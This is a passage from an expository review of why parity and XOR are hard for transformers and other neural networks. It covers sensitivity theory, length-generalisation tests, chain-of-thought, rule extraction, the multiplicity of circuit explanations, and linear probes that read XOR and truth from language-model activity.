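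"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that a transformer computing a function as sensitive as parity sits at an isolated point in parameter space. Even a small random change to the parameters greatly changes the output on long enough strings. With answers coded as −1 and 1, the average squared change approaches at least 1 in wide networks, however small the change to the parameters. Replacing every answer with 0 would also give an average squared change of 1.

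A calculation simpler than their proof illustrates the problem. Suppose a network estimates the number of 1s from an average and a weight is 0.1% too large. On a random 20-bit string, the estimate is off by about 0.01, which is too little to change the answer. On a random 2,000-bit string, it is off by about 1, which makes an even count look odd. Longer strings therefore require more precise weights.

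Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the sharpness of the solutions, meaning how much small parameter changes disturbed the output, rose steadily with length. For majority and the other less sensitive functions they tried, sharpness was far lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit parity, the error dropped suddenly and sharpness jumped at the same moment.

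The theorem applies only to very long inputs, and it describes where the solutions lie, not the path training takes. It also covers only encoders, which are transformers where every position has access to the whole input, whereas language models usually let each position use only earlier positions.

The preference for low sensitivity also fits the withheld-row results. Reversing parity on one row of the four-bit table lowers the function's average sensitivity from 4 to 3.5, so a learner with this preference would get the missing row wrong.

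### Length tests on small transformers

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories of what transformers can do against experiments on 19 tasks. The first set of experiments trained and tested a four-layer transformer on strings of the same length, and it failed on parity even at eight bits. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, and in the runs with the most data the network processed about half a million examples, or roughly 2,000 per string. Its accuracy on the training examples was still only 50% to 59%.

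A transformer's failure to learn a table of 256 rows is unlikely to come from a limit on what it can represent. Several of the theories classed parity as hard because of such a limit, and Altabaa and colleagues conclude that these theories correctly predicted the failure but misidentified its cause. Hahn and Rofin did obtain transformers that computed parity at up to 30 bits, although they discarded the runs that hadn't succeeded. Both results fit the claim that solutions exist but training has trouble reaching them.

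Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on inputs of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on inputs of up to 256 bits. They combined three network sizes with nine position encodings and trained each of the 27 combinations from five random starts. A combination passed if at least one of its five networks had 95% accuracy or higher at every tested length. None passed on parity, but some passed on majority.

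Position encoding mattered on other tasks, including a version of XOR. When the answer was the XOR of just the seventh and twelfth bits, some transformers stayed accurate on strings of up to 256 bits, but only with certain encodings. Longer strings in that task just add more bits to ignore, whereas in full parity every added bit can reverse the answer.

A 2025 framework by Huang and colleagues aims to predict which tasks will generalize to longer inputs. They consider an ideal learner that picks the least complex transformer fitting all inputs up to some length. They prove that this learner will be right on longer inputs if the task can be written as a program in a restricted language called C-RASP, in a version suited to the position encoding. C-RASP programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. A program can compute majority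 by comparing the number of 1s with the number of 0s, but it can't test whether a count is odd. Huang and colleagues proved that parity can't be written in the language, even with some extra position information.

The framework therefore gives no guarantee for parity, but it doesn't prove that every transformer must fail. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers can extend to longer inputs on a task outside C-RASP, in which the model must find the last earlier occurrence of the final symbol and output whatever followed it. Five of the 27 combinations handled this at up to 256 symbols. Still, C-RASP matched 13 of the 16 length results they could compare, more than any of the other six theories.

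### Writing the steps down

A language model generates text one piece at a time and reads what it has already written, so it can write out each state of the procedure before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each new state depends on only two bits, the previous state and the next bit of the string, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the string's length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write every state, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

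Kim and Suzuki's proof, described earlier, shows that such steps can also make parity quick to learn. But the theorem covers a fixed input size, and learning parity quickly at one size doesn't guarantee correct answers at another.

A model that writes out the running parity after each bit still has to find the next bit in the input. If it reads a 20-bit string and then writes 20 parity states, each state comes the same distance after the bit it needs, so the model could learn to look back that distance. With a 40-bit string the distance is twice as long, and the model would use the wrong bits while still computing XOR correctly. Writing each bit next to its new state would make this mistake visible, but the model would still have to copy the right bit. If training includes several lengths, no single distance works for all of them. The step format and the position encoding therefore affect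 whether correct XOR operations lead to a correct answer.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a language model trained to pass an internal state along as it processes the input. When tested on sequences with more updates than in training, up to 100, it generalized better than a model that wrote out its steps.

Small mistakes also add up. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing the wrong state at each step and otherwise follows the procedure. One mistake reverses the final answer and a second reverses it back, so the model's accuracy would be about 91% at 10 bits, 68% at 50 and 57% at 100. A model that follows the procedure almost perfectly can therefore score near chance on long strings, and only its written steps would distinguish it from a model that guesses.

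*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, got 49.6% of parity problems right when answering directly, the same as guessing. With written reasoning, it got 76.5%, using more than 10,000 characters on average. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning reached 98.3% in about 1,700 characters. Its steps followed a shorter and more regular pattern. The regular format probably helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the training. Answers that ran past a length limit also counted as wrong, which may have lowered Qwen3-8B's score with written reasoning.

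### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Larger models also fail on parity when they have to answer immediately. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the shortest string whose parity OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, would get wrong. Without written reasoning or tools, the model was right on all 30 strings of up to four bits. At five bits, it wrongly answered 1 for 11000, which has two 1s. A single error among the 32 five-bit strings is enough to count as a failure at that length, so the result doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

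Altabaa and colleagues measured how accurately five models computed the parity of strings of 8 to 128 bits without written reasoning. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt included a definition of parity, three solved examples and a string with spaces between its bits. No model reached 95% accuracy on 128-bit strings.

Sensitivity can't fully explain these failures, because the same models also failed at 128 bits on majority, a task that small transformers learn and extend to longer strings. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that training data, how a model splits text and learning many tasks together also matter.

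With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at up to 128 bits or symbols. The listed exceptions are certain bracket, addition and lookup tasks but not parity, which implies an accuracy of at least 95% on parity at 128 bits. The model and prompts were the same with reasoning on and off, so the difference between the two conditions is the written steps.

A model that can run code can solve parity more easily by writing a one-line program that counts the 1s and takes the remainder after dividing by 2. The program is right at any length the computer can store, so the remaining risks are that the model copies the string wrongly or doesn't use the program. Sato describes the second risk with calculators, where a model may work out a small problem itself to save effort and get it wrong.

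The newest model in either set of tests dates from March 2026, and later models may do better even without written steps.

### Whether written steps count as having the rule

A model that writes its steps works much like a recurrent network, with the text storing the state between steps. At each step, the network finds the next bit and applies XOR. If this means that the rule belongs to the network and its text together, then most people don't have the rule on their own either, because hardly anyone can tell whether a 40-bit string has an odd number of 1s without counting them or crossing them off in pairs.

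Whether a model follows the parity rule depends on which of the earlier senses of following a rule is used. In the conformity sense, GPT-5 follows the rule closely over the lengths tested when it reasons, but not when it answers without reasoning. In the explicit sense, a statement of the rule must help cause the answers. The prompt in Altabaa and colleagues' tests stated that parity is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, but all five models still failed on long strings when they answered immediately, so having the statement was not enough. Changing "odd" to "even" in the prompt and checking whether the answers reverse could show whether the statement guides the model when it does reason.

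A model follows an implicit rule only if a common mechanism produces its answers, and written steps make this easy to test. In the example above, the states for 10110 are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. If someone changes the third state to 1 and the model computes each later state from the one before, it will write 0 and 0 and give the wrong final answer, 0. If it works out the answer without relying on the written steps, it will still answer 1. Qwen3-8B's direct score of 49.6% suggests that this model, at least, had no other way to work out the answer.

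A model may also record its progress internally as well as in the text. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied language models that count items in a long document by listing them. As the models listed each item, their internal activity contained compact and clearly separate representations of how far they had got. If the same is true of parity, changing a written state would make the text conflict with the internal record, and the model's next step would show which it relies on.

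## Looking inside trained networks for logic gates

Most networks don't output their intermediate steps, so researchers have to study their weights and the activity of their units to learn how they reach an answer. The oldest method is rule extraction, which translates a trained network into logical statements.

### From weights to rules

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published one of the best-known methods in 1993. It sorts a unit's incoming weights into groups of similar size and gives every weight in a group the group's average value. Only the number of active inputs in each group then matters, so the unit often reduces to an M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of N conditions hold. OR of two inputs is a 1-of-2 rule and AND is a 2-of-2 rule. XOR requires both rules, because it is true when the 1-of-2 rule holds and the 2-of-2 rule doesn't.

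*NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) redesigns the unit to make such rules easier to read. In the simplest version, the unit applies a separate threshold to each input and then adds up the results, instead of applying one threshold to the sum. Each threshold is a condition on one input, so the sum counts how many conditions hold.

Their example is MONK-2, a standard test problem with six attributes that have whole-number values from 1 to 4. The class is 1 when exactly two attributes equal 1. In the network they show, the first thresholds are at 1.1, so each checks whether an attribute is 1. In the next layer, one unit comes on if the number of attributes equal to 1 is above 1.9, another comes on if it is below 2.1, and the output requires both. XOR is the same kind of rule, in which exactly one of two conditions must be true, and thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1 would produce it.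 The redesigned networks scored 100% on MONK-2, compared with 87.6% for ordinary ones.

They also scored 100% with hard thresholds on an XOR data set of random points in a square. The design has an advantage there because thresholds on single inputs can only produce horizontal and vertical boundaries. These fit the quadrant rule, but could only approximate the strip's diagonal edges with a staircase of small steps. When the true boundary was a single diagonal line, the same design scored 98.9%, while logistic regression, which fits one straight line, scored 100%. The design that made the rule readable therefore also favoured extending XOR beyond its four rows by quadrants rather than by a strip.

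Siciliano and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can still be difficult. The rules can become very long, and with smooth thresholds they are only approximate.

Researchers can check an extracted rule against the correct labels, which measures its accuracy, or against the network's own answers, which measures its fidelity. If a network has learned XOR, the extracted XOR rule has perfect accuracy and fidelity on the four rows of the truth table. On other inputs, fidelity depends on which ones are tested. For example, the XOR rule extracted from the hand-built sum network can be applied to other points by rounding each input to 0 or 1. The rule and the network then agree at all four corners of the unit square but on only 75% of its area. They disagree where both inputs are below 0.5 but add up to more than 0.5, and where both are above 0.5 but add up to less than 1.5.

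Even perfect fidelity wouldn't show how the network computes its outputs. The sum network and the difference network both yield the rule XOR, although their hidden units compute different functions. Telling the two networks apart requires labeling those units.

### The gates in a hundred small networks

In an informal study, researchers trained a network with two hidden units with S-shaped activation functions on XOR 100 times. Only a few runs got all four rows of the truth table right. The most common result was three out of four.

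The researchers grouped the trained networks by how similar their weights were and identified the logic gate each unit approximated. In the successful networks, the hidden units approximated NAND (the inputs are not both on) and NOR (neither input is on). The researchers described the output unit as an implication. That can't be literally right, because "if NAND, then NOR" is true when the two inputs are equal, which is the reverse of XOR. The negated implication, "NAND but not NOR", gives XOR because it is true when at least one input is on but not both.

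In the networks stuck at 75%, all three units were NOR gates. The two hidden units gave the same output, and the third unit inverted it, so the network computed OR. OR matches XOR on every row except (1, 1). These networks therefore learned the same wrong function as a linear unit trained without (1, 1), even though their training data included that row.

The gate labels explain the scores, but the study provides little evidence about how often training succeeds. Swapping the two hidden units would not change the function, so each successful network should have been equally likely to have either arrangement, but all of them had the same one. If there had been six successes, for example, this would happen by chance only about once in 32 times. The researchers attributed this to the small sample and suspected that poor starting weights had caused the many failures.

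With a third hidden unit, training succeeded much more easily. In about 70% of 20 runs, deleting one hidden unit still left a working XOR network. In at least one of the other runs, two hidden units computed the same gate, and each supplied half the weight that the output needed from it. Deleting either unit broke the network, but doubling the outgoing weight of the other repaired it. Deletion alone would have wrongly suggested that the network needed both units.

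### Two ways to search for an explanation

These labels came from looking at the weights and choosing a gate that fitted. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation that meets the usual standards. They used networks so small that they could check almost every possible explanation.

Their first strategy starts from the network. They define a circuit as a set of units and connections that includes a path from input to output. To test a circuit, they deleted everything outside it and ran what was left. If the result matched the full network on every test input, they called the circuit perfect.

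They then looked for gates in each perfect circuit by choosing a cutoff for each unit and counting activity above it as 1 and activity below it as 0. The resulting mapping is consistent if running the network as far as a unit and applying its cutoff gives the same value as applying the cutoffs to the unit's inputs and then applying the gate. In the sum network, a cutoff of 0.5 makes h1 an OR gate and h2 an AND gate, and the output is "h1 but not h2". This mapping is consistent on all four rows.

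In the second strategy, researchers start from an algorithm and look for a part of the network that corresponds to each step. To test each match, they run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity in that part. They then run the network on another input, the base, replacing that part's activity with the recorded activity, and make the same substitution in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer. If it is 100% for every step, the two are perfectly causally aligned.

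For the sum network, the algorithm might be "compute OR and AND, then answer 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0". If we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and paste the source's h2 into the base run, the algorithm has 1 for both OR and AND, so it answers 0. The network's output is 1 − 2 = −1, which is also class 0. The algorithm and the network also agree on the other pairs, for both hidden units.

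Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and applied both strategies. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. For the second strategy they tried only two algorithms, and both aligned perfectly, in 159 different ways even after they discarded redundant versions.

### Where the extra readings come from

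The paper lists the readings in more detail for another XOR network of the same size. One of its circuits has two units in each hidden layer and 24 valid readings, few enough to compare by hand.

Some of the choice comes from having to turn each unit's activity into 0 or 1. Both first-layer units become less active as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to two. A high cutoff makes a unit NOR, and a lower one makes it NAND. In half of the 24 readings, the first unit is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half the reverse is true. Nothing in the network favours either choice. Allowing each unit three values, one for each possible number of 1s, would remove the need to choose. The paper's definitions permit this, but its search covered only binary values.

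The rest of the choice between descriptions comes from combinations of signals that never occur. When NOR is 1, both inputs are off, so NAND is also 1. A gate that receives these two signals therefore has no row in its truth table for NOR = 1 and NAND = 0. One unit in the second layer is on only when NAND and NOR are both 0. "Not NAND" and "neither NAND nor NOR" describe it equally well, because they differ only on the missing row.

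This is the same problem as the withheld row, but inside the network. The 24 readings use only six sets of cutoffs. Each set has four readings, which differ only on combinations that don't occur. An experimenter could distinguish many of these readings by forcing the units into the missing combinations.

Interchange interventions can do this, and they left far fewer candidates for the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four aligned perfectly with the network, in 12 different placements. All four are versions of "at least one, and not both". A standard law of logic turns one into another, and the remaining two repeat the check for "at least one" unnecessarily. The placements differ partly because some units duplicate others. The network's 59 perfect circuits, by comparison, had 114,230 gate readings in total. The two searches considered different kinds of candidate, so interventions don't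 account for the whole difference. Still, the causal test came much closer to a single rule than the raw totals suggest.

### What changes the number of readings

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks, each trained on a two-input gate. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of aligned placements from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one aligned placement, and none had exactly one gate reading. The counts exclude networks in which a search found nothing. They are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out a sizeable share of the network.

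Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change beyond four. A network of fixed size has fewer spare units when it has more to compute.

Small random noise in the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The circuits found with noise may contain more units, which would explain the increase because each extra unit multiplies the number of possible readings. Noise did not significantly affect the causal alignments.

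The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

### No single rule, or tests that are too weak?

A network with thousands of valid readings might contain no single rule, or the tests might be too weak to identify the one it has. The 24 readings of the small circuit mostly point to weak tests. For some networks, though, better tests wouldn't help.

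*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, describes a network with three hidden units: h1 copies x1, h2 copies x2, and h3 computes AND. The network outputs 1 when h1 + h2 − 2·h3 is above 0.5. Two fictional students explain this differently. Alice reads the output as the OR of h1 − h3 ("x1 without x2") and h2 − h3 ("x2 without x1"). Bob reads it as the AND of 1 − h3 (NAND) and h1 + h2 − h3 (OR).

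Alice and Bob are both right, and causal tests on their signals can't decide between their accounts. Alice's two signals are never both 1 on ordinary inputs, but if both are forced to 1, the network outputs 1, as an OR gate should. Bob's two signals are never both 0 on ordinary inputs, but if both are forced to 0, the network outputs 0, as an AND gate should. Davies's common-cause test also depended on the wording of the rule, but here two wordings fit a single network equally well.

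The example doesn't support the post's conclusion that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective. Alice and Bob agree about every weight, and both must accept that switching off h3 turns the network into OR. They disagree only about which sums of units to treat as signals. An explanation that left out the interaction between x1 and x2 would be wrong.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Alice's and Bob's explanations are equally useful to a designer who wants to know what an XOR network will do with an unusual input.

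Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation, and they doubted that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They saw more promise in the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the theory's strict standard of equivalence makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations.

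Causal abstraction can also be too permissive. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A complex mapping can then recover the input from those activations and compute the algorithm's steps itself. In experiments, even networks with random weights reached nearly perfect alignment. Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents this, but the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant features linearly.

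*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights to see how much of the result remains. For XOR, this comparison needs care because an untrained network can compute the function by chance. Méloux and colleagues found several valid interpretations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate. The analysis can therefore find a real gate that training didn't produce.

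The paper also distinguishes two reasons why many explanations may fit a network. There may be too little evidence to choose between them, in which case it helps to restrict what counts as an explanation. Or the network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient by itself, much as the memorising and generalising groups of units coexisted in Merrill and colleagues' parity networks. In that case, more targeted interventions are the better remedy.

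Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) have since tested how far the problem extends to language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they extracted 75 circuits from five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence by copying, and the researchers varied only how common the copied words or word pieces were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and swapping internal activity between the conditions made no reliable difference. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

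To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to switch between two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. The tests detected a difference. The researchers concluded that finding different circuits isn't enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the choices a careful analyst might make, reports instead that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model was unsure and less common when it was confident. The number of explanations therefore needs measuring case by case, and a large number doesn't by itself show that a network has no rule.

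### Reading XOR from a language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so researchers often ask only whether its activity contains a particular piece of information. The activity at one position in one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a single unit trained to detect a feature, such as whether a statement is true, from such points. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the feature is linearly readable.

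A probe is a single unit, so it can't compute the XOR of two features, a and b, if the model only stores each in its own direction. It can compute OR and AND, since both depend on whether a + b passes some cutoff. It can compute XOR only if the activity contains something more, such as a third direction that represents "a and b". With that direction, a probe can compute all 16 Boolean functions of a and b.

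An interpretability researcher found it so implausible that language models often have this third direction, even for features with no obvious connection, that he tried to refute the claim. He gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B true and false statements about where cities are. Some contained "not", and he put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A probe could read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, though no obvious task requires it. The same was true of every other pair of features he tried.

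A probe could easily fit its training data, with about 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions, but he measured accuracy on held-out statements. He also subtracted the average activity separately for statements with and without "not". This made "not" unreadable to a linear probe, but its XOR with "Alice" remained readable.

Accuracy was lower in a different model, where another researcher probed for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews and got no more than 75%. A probe that computes OR also scores 75% when the four combinations are equally common, so this result isn't evidence of XOR. The small networks that had ended up with three NOR gates scored 75% too.

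### Why XOR might be readable

A linear probe can sometimes read XOR from nonlinear units that nobody designed or trained to compute it. For example, a ReLU unit with arbitrary weights, f = ReLU(0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6), outputs 0.2 when only a is 1, 0.7 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A probe that computes 1.8a + b − 4f gives exactly XOR.

| a | b | f | 1.8a + b − 4f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
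| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Most units that are on for some of the four combinations of a and b and off for others would let a probe read XOR, though the probe would need different weights. In a real model, each unit also responds to many other features, which would add noise to this signal. If many units carry information about a and b, a probe can average out much of the noise. An informal simulation supports this. XOR was readable after several layers of random ReLU units, as long as the features were represented redundantly.

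The researcher who ran the LLaMA experiments doubted that chance explained his results. He repeated the experiments after shuffling the model's weights, and took the new results as evidence against chance. But shuffling destroys the trained model's useful structure along with the specific things it has learned. It may have removed the redundancy that the simulation needed, so the shuffling results don't clearly conflict with the simulation's.

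Interference between features could also let a probe read XOR. The model might represent a in a slightly different direction when b is present, perhaps because the same attention units help carry both. This shift occurs only when a and b are both 1, so it is a weak signal for AND. A probe can put a large weight on that signal and read XOR, even though the shift does not help the model.

The model may also compute features that resemble AND because they are useful, such as one that detects the first name Michael together with the surname Jordan. The LLaMA researcher favoured the explanation that a probe can combine many such features, each slightly related to "a and b". He admitted that it would be surprising to find enough of them for a pair as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not".

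Some XORs are useful in themselves. A statement with "not" is true when the claim without it is false, so its truth is the XOR of "the plain claim is true" and "the statement contains not". A model might compute many XORs in its early layers because any of them might be useful in later layers. But it can't compute the XOR of every combination of its features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making every XOR of N independent features readable, including XORs of three or more, takes at least 2^(N/2) dimensions. A model with 5,120 dimensions could therefore do this for at most 24 features.

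These explanations can all be partly right, and a probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, probes detect what a network's activity encodes, whether or not the network uses it. In the paper's demonstration, a probe trained on a language model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. To find out whether a model uses an XOR, researchers have to change the activity along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers change, as Lampinen and colleagues did with parity in a much smaller network.

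### Probes meant to find truth

Unused XORs can still mislead a probe. If a probe for truth, a, is trained only on statements that begin with "Alice", b never varies, so a and the XOR of a and b carry the same information. The probe can rely on either or both. On statements that begin with "Bob", the XOR's relation to a reverses. The experiment in which Abbe and colleagues froze one input has the same ambiguity, but here it lies inside the model's activity.

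How well the probe works on "Bob" statements depends on the strength of each signal. A typical probe gives each direction a weight roughly proportional to the strength of its signal. If the strengths are s for truth and t for the XOR, the probe's margin is proportional to s² + t² on "Alice" statements and to s² − t² on "Bob" statements. With equal strengths, the margin on "Bob" statements is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR signal is a third as strong as the truth signal, the margin on "Bob" statements is 80% of the margin on "Alice" statements, and the probe should still work on most of them.

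In LLaMA, the simple features had stronger signals than their XOR. "Not" and "Alice" accounted for some of the largest differences in activity between statements, while their XOR appeared only among smaller ones. A truth probe trained on "Alice" statements also worked on "Bob" statements. But a probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements that contained it, perhaps partly because of XOR signals.

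The danger is greater for methods that look for truth without labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, takes each question twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false". It trains a probe to give the two versions opposite answers, because only one can be correct. Before training, it removes the average difference between the "true" and "false" versions so that the probe can't just detect which word is there.

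Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method after adding the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the other half. Sometimes the resulting probe distinguished banana questions from shed questions instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. It computed the XOR of "ends with banana" and "contains false", which is 1 for the "true" version of a banana question and 0 for the "false" version, and the reverse for a shed question. The two outputs are always opposite, as the method requires, even though they don't depend on which answer is correct.

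Removing XORs from the activity wouldn't solve this, because the signal the method is meant to find is also an XOR. A version is wrong when either the right answer to the question is "false" or the word added is "false", but not both. The banana probe and the truth probe have the same logical form, and requiring opposite answers doesn't distinguish them.
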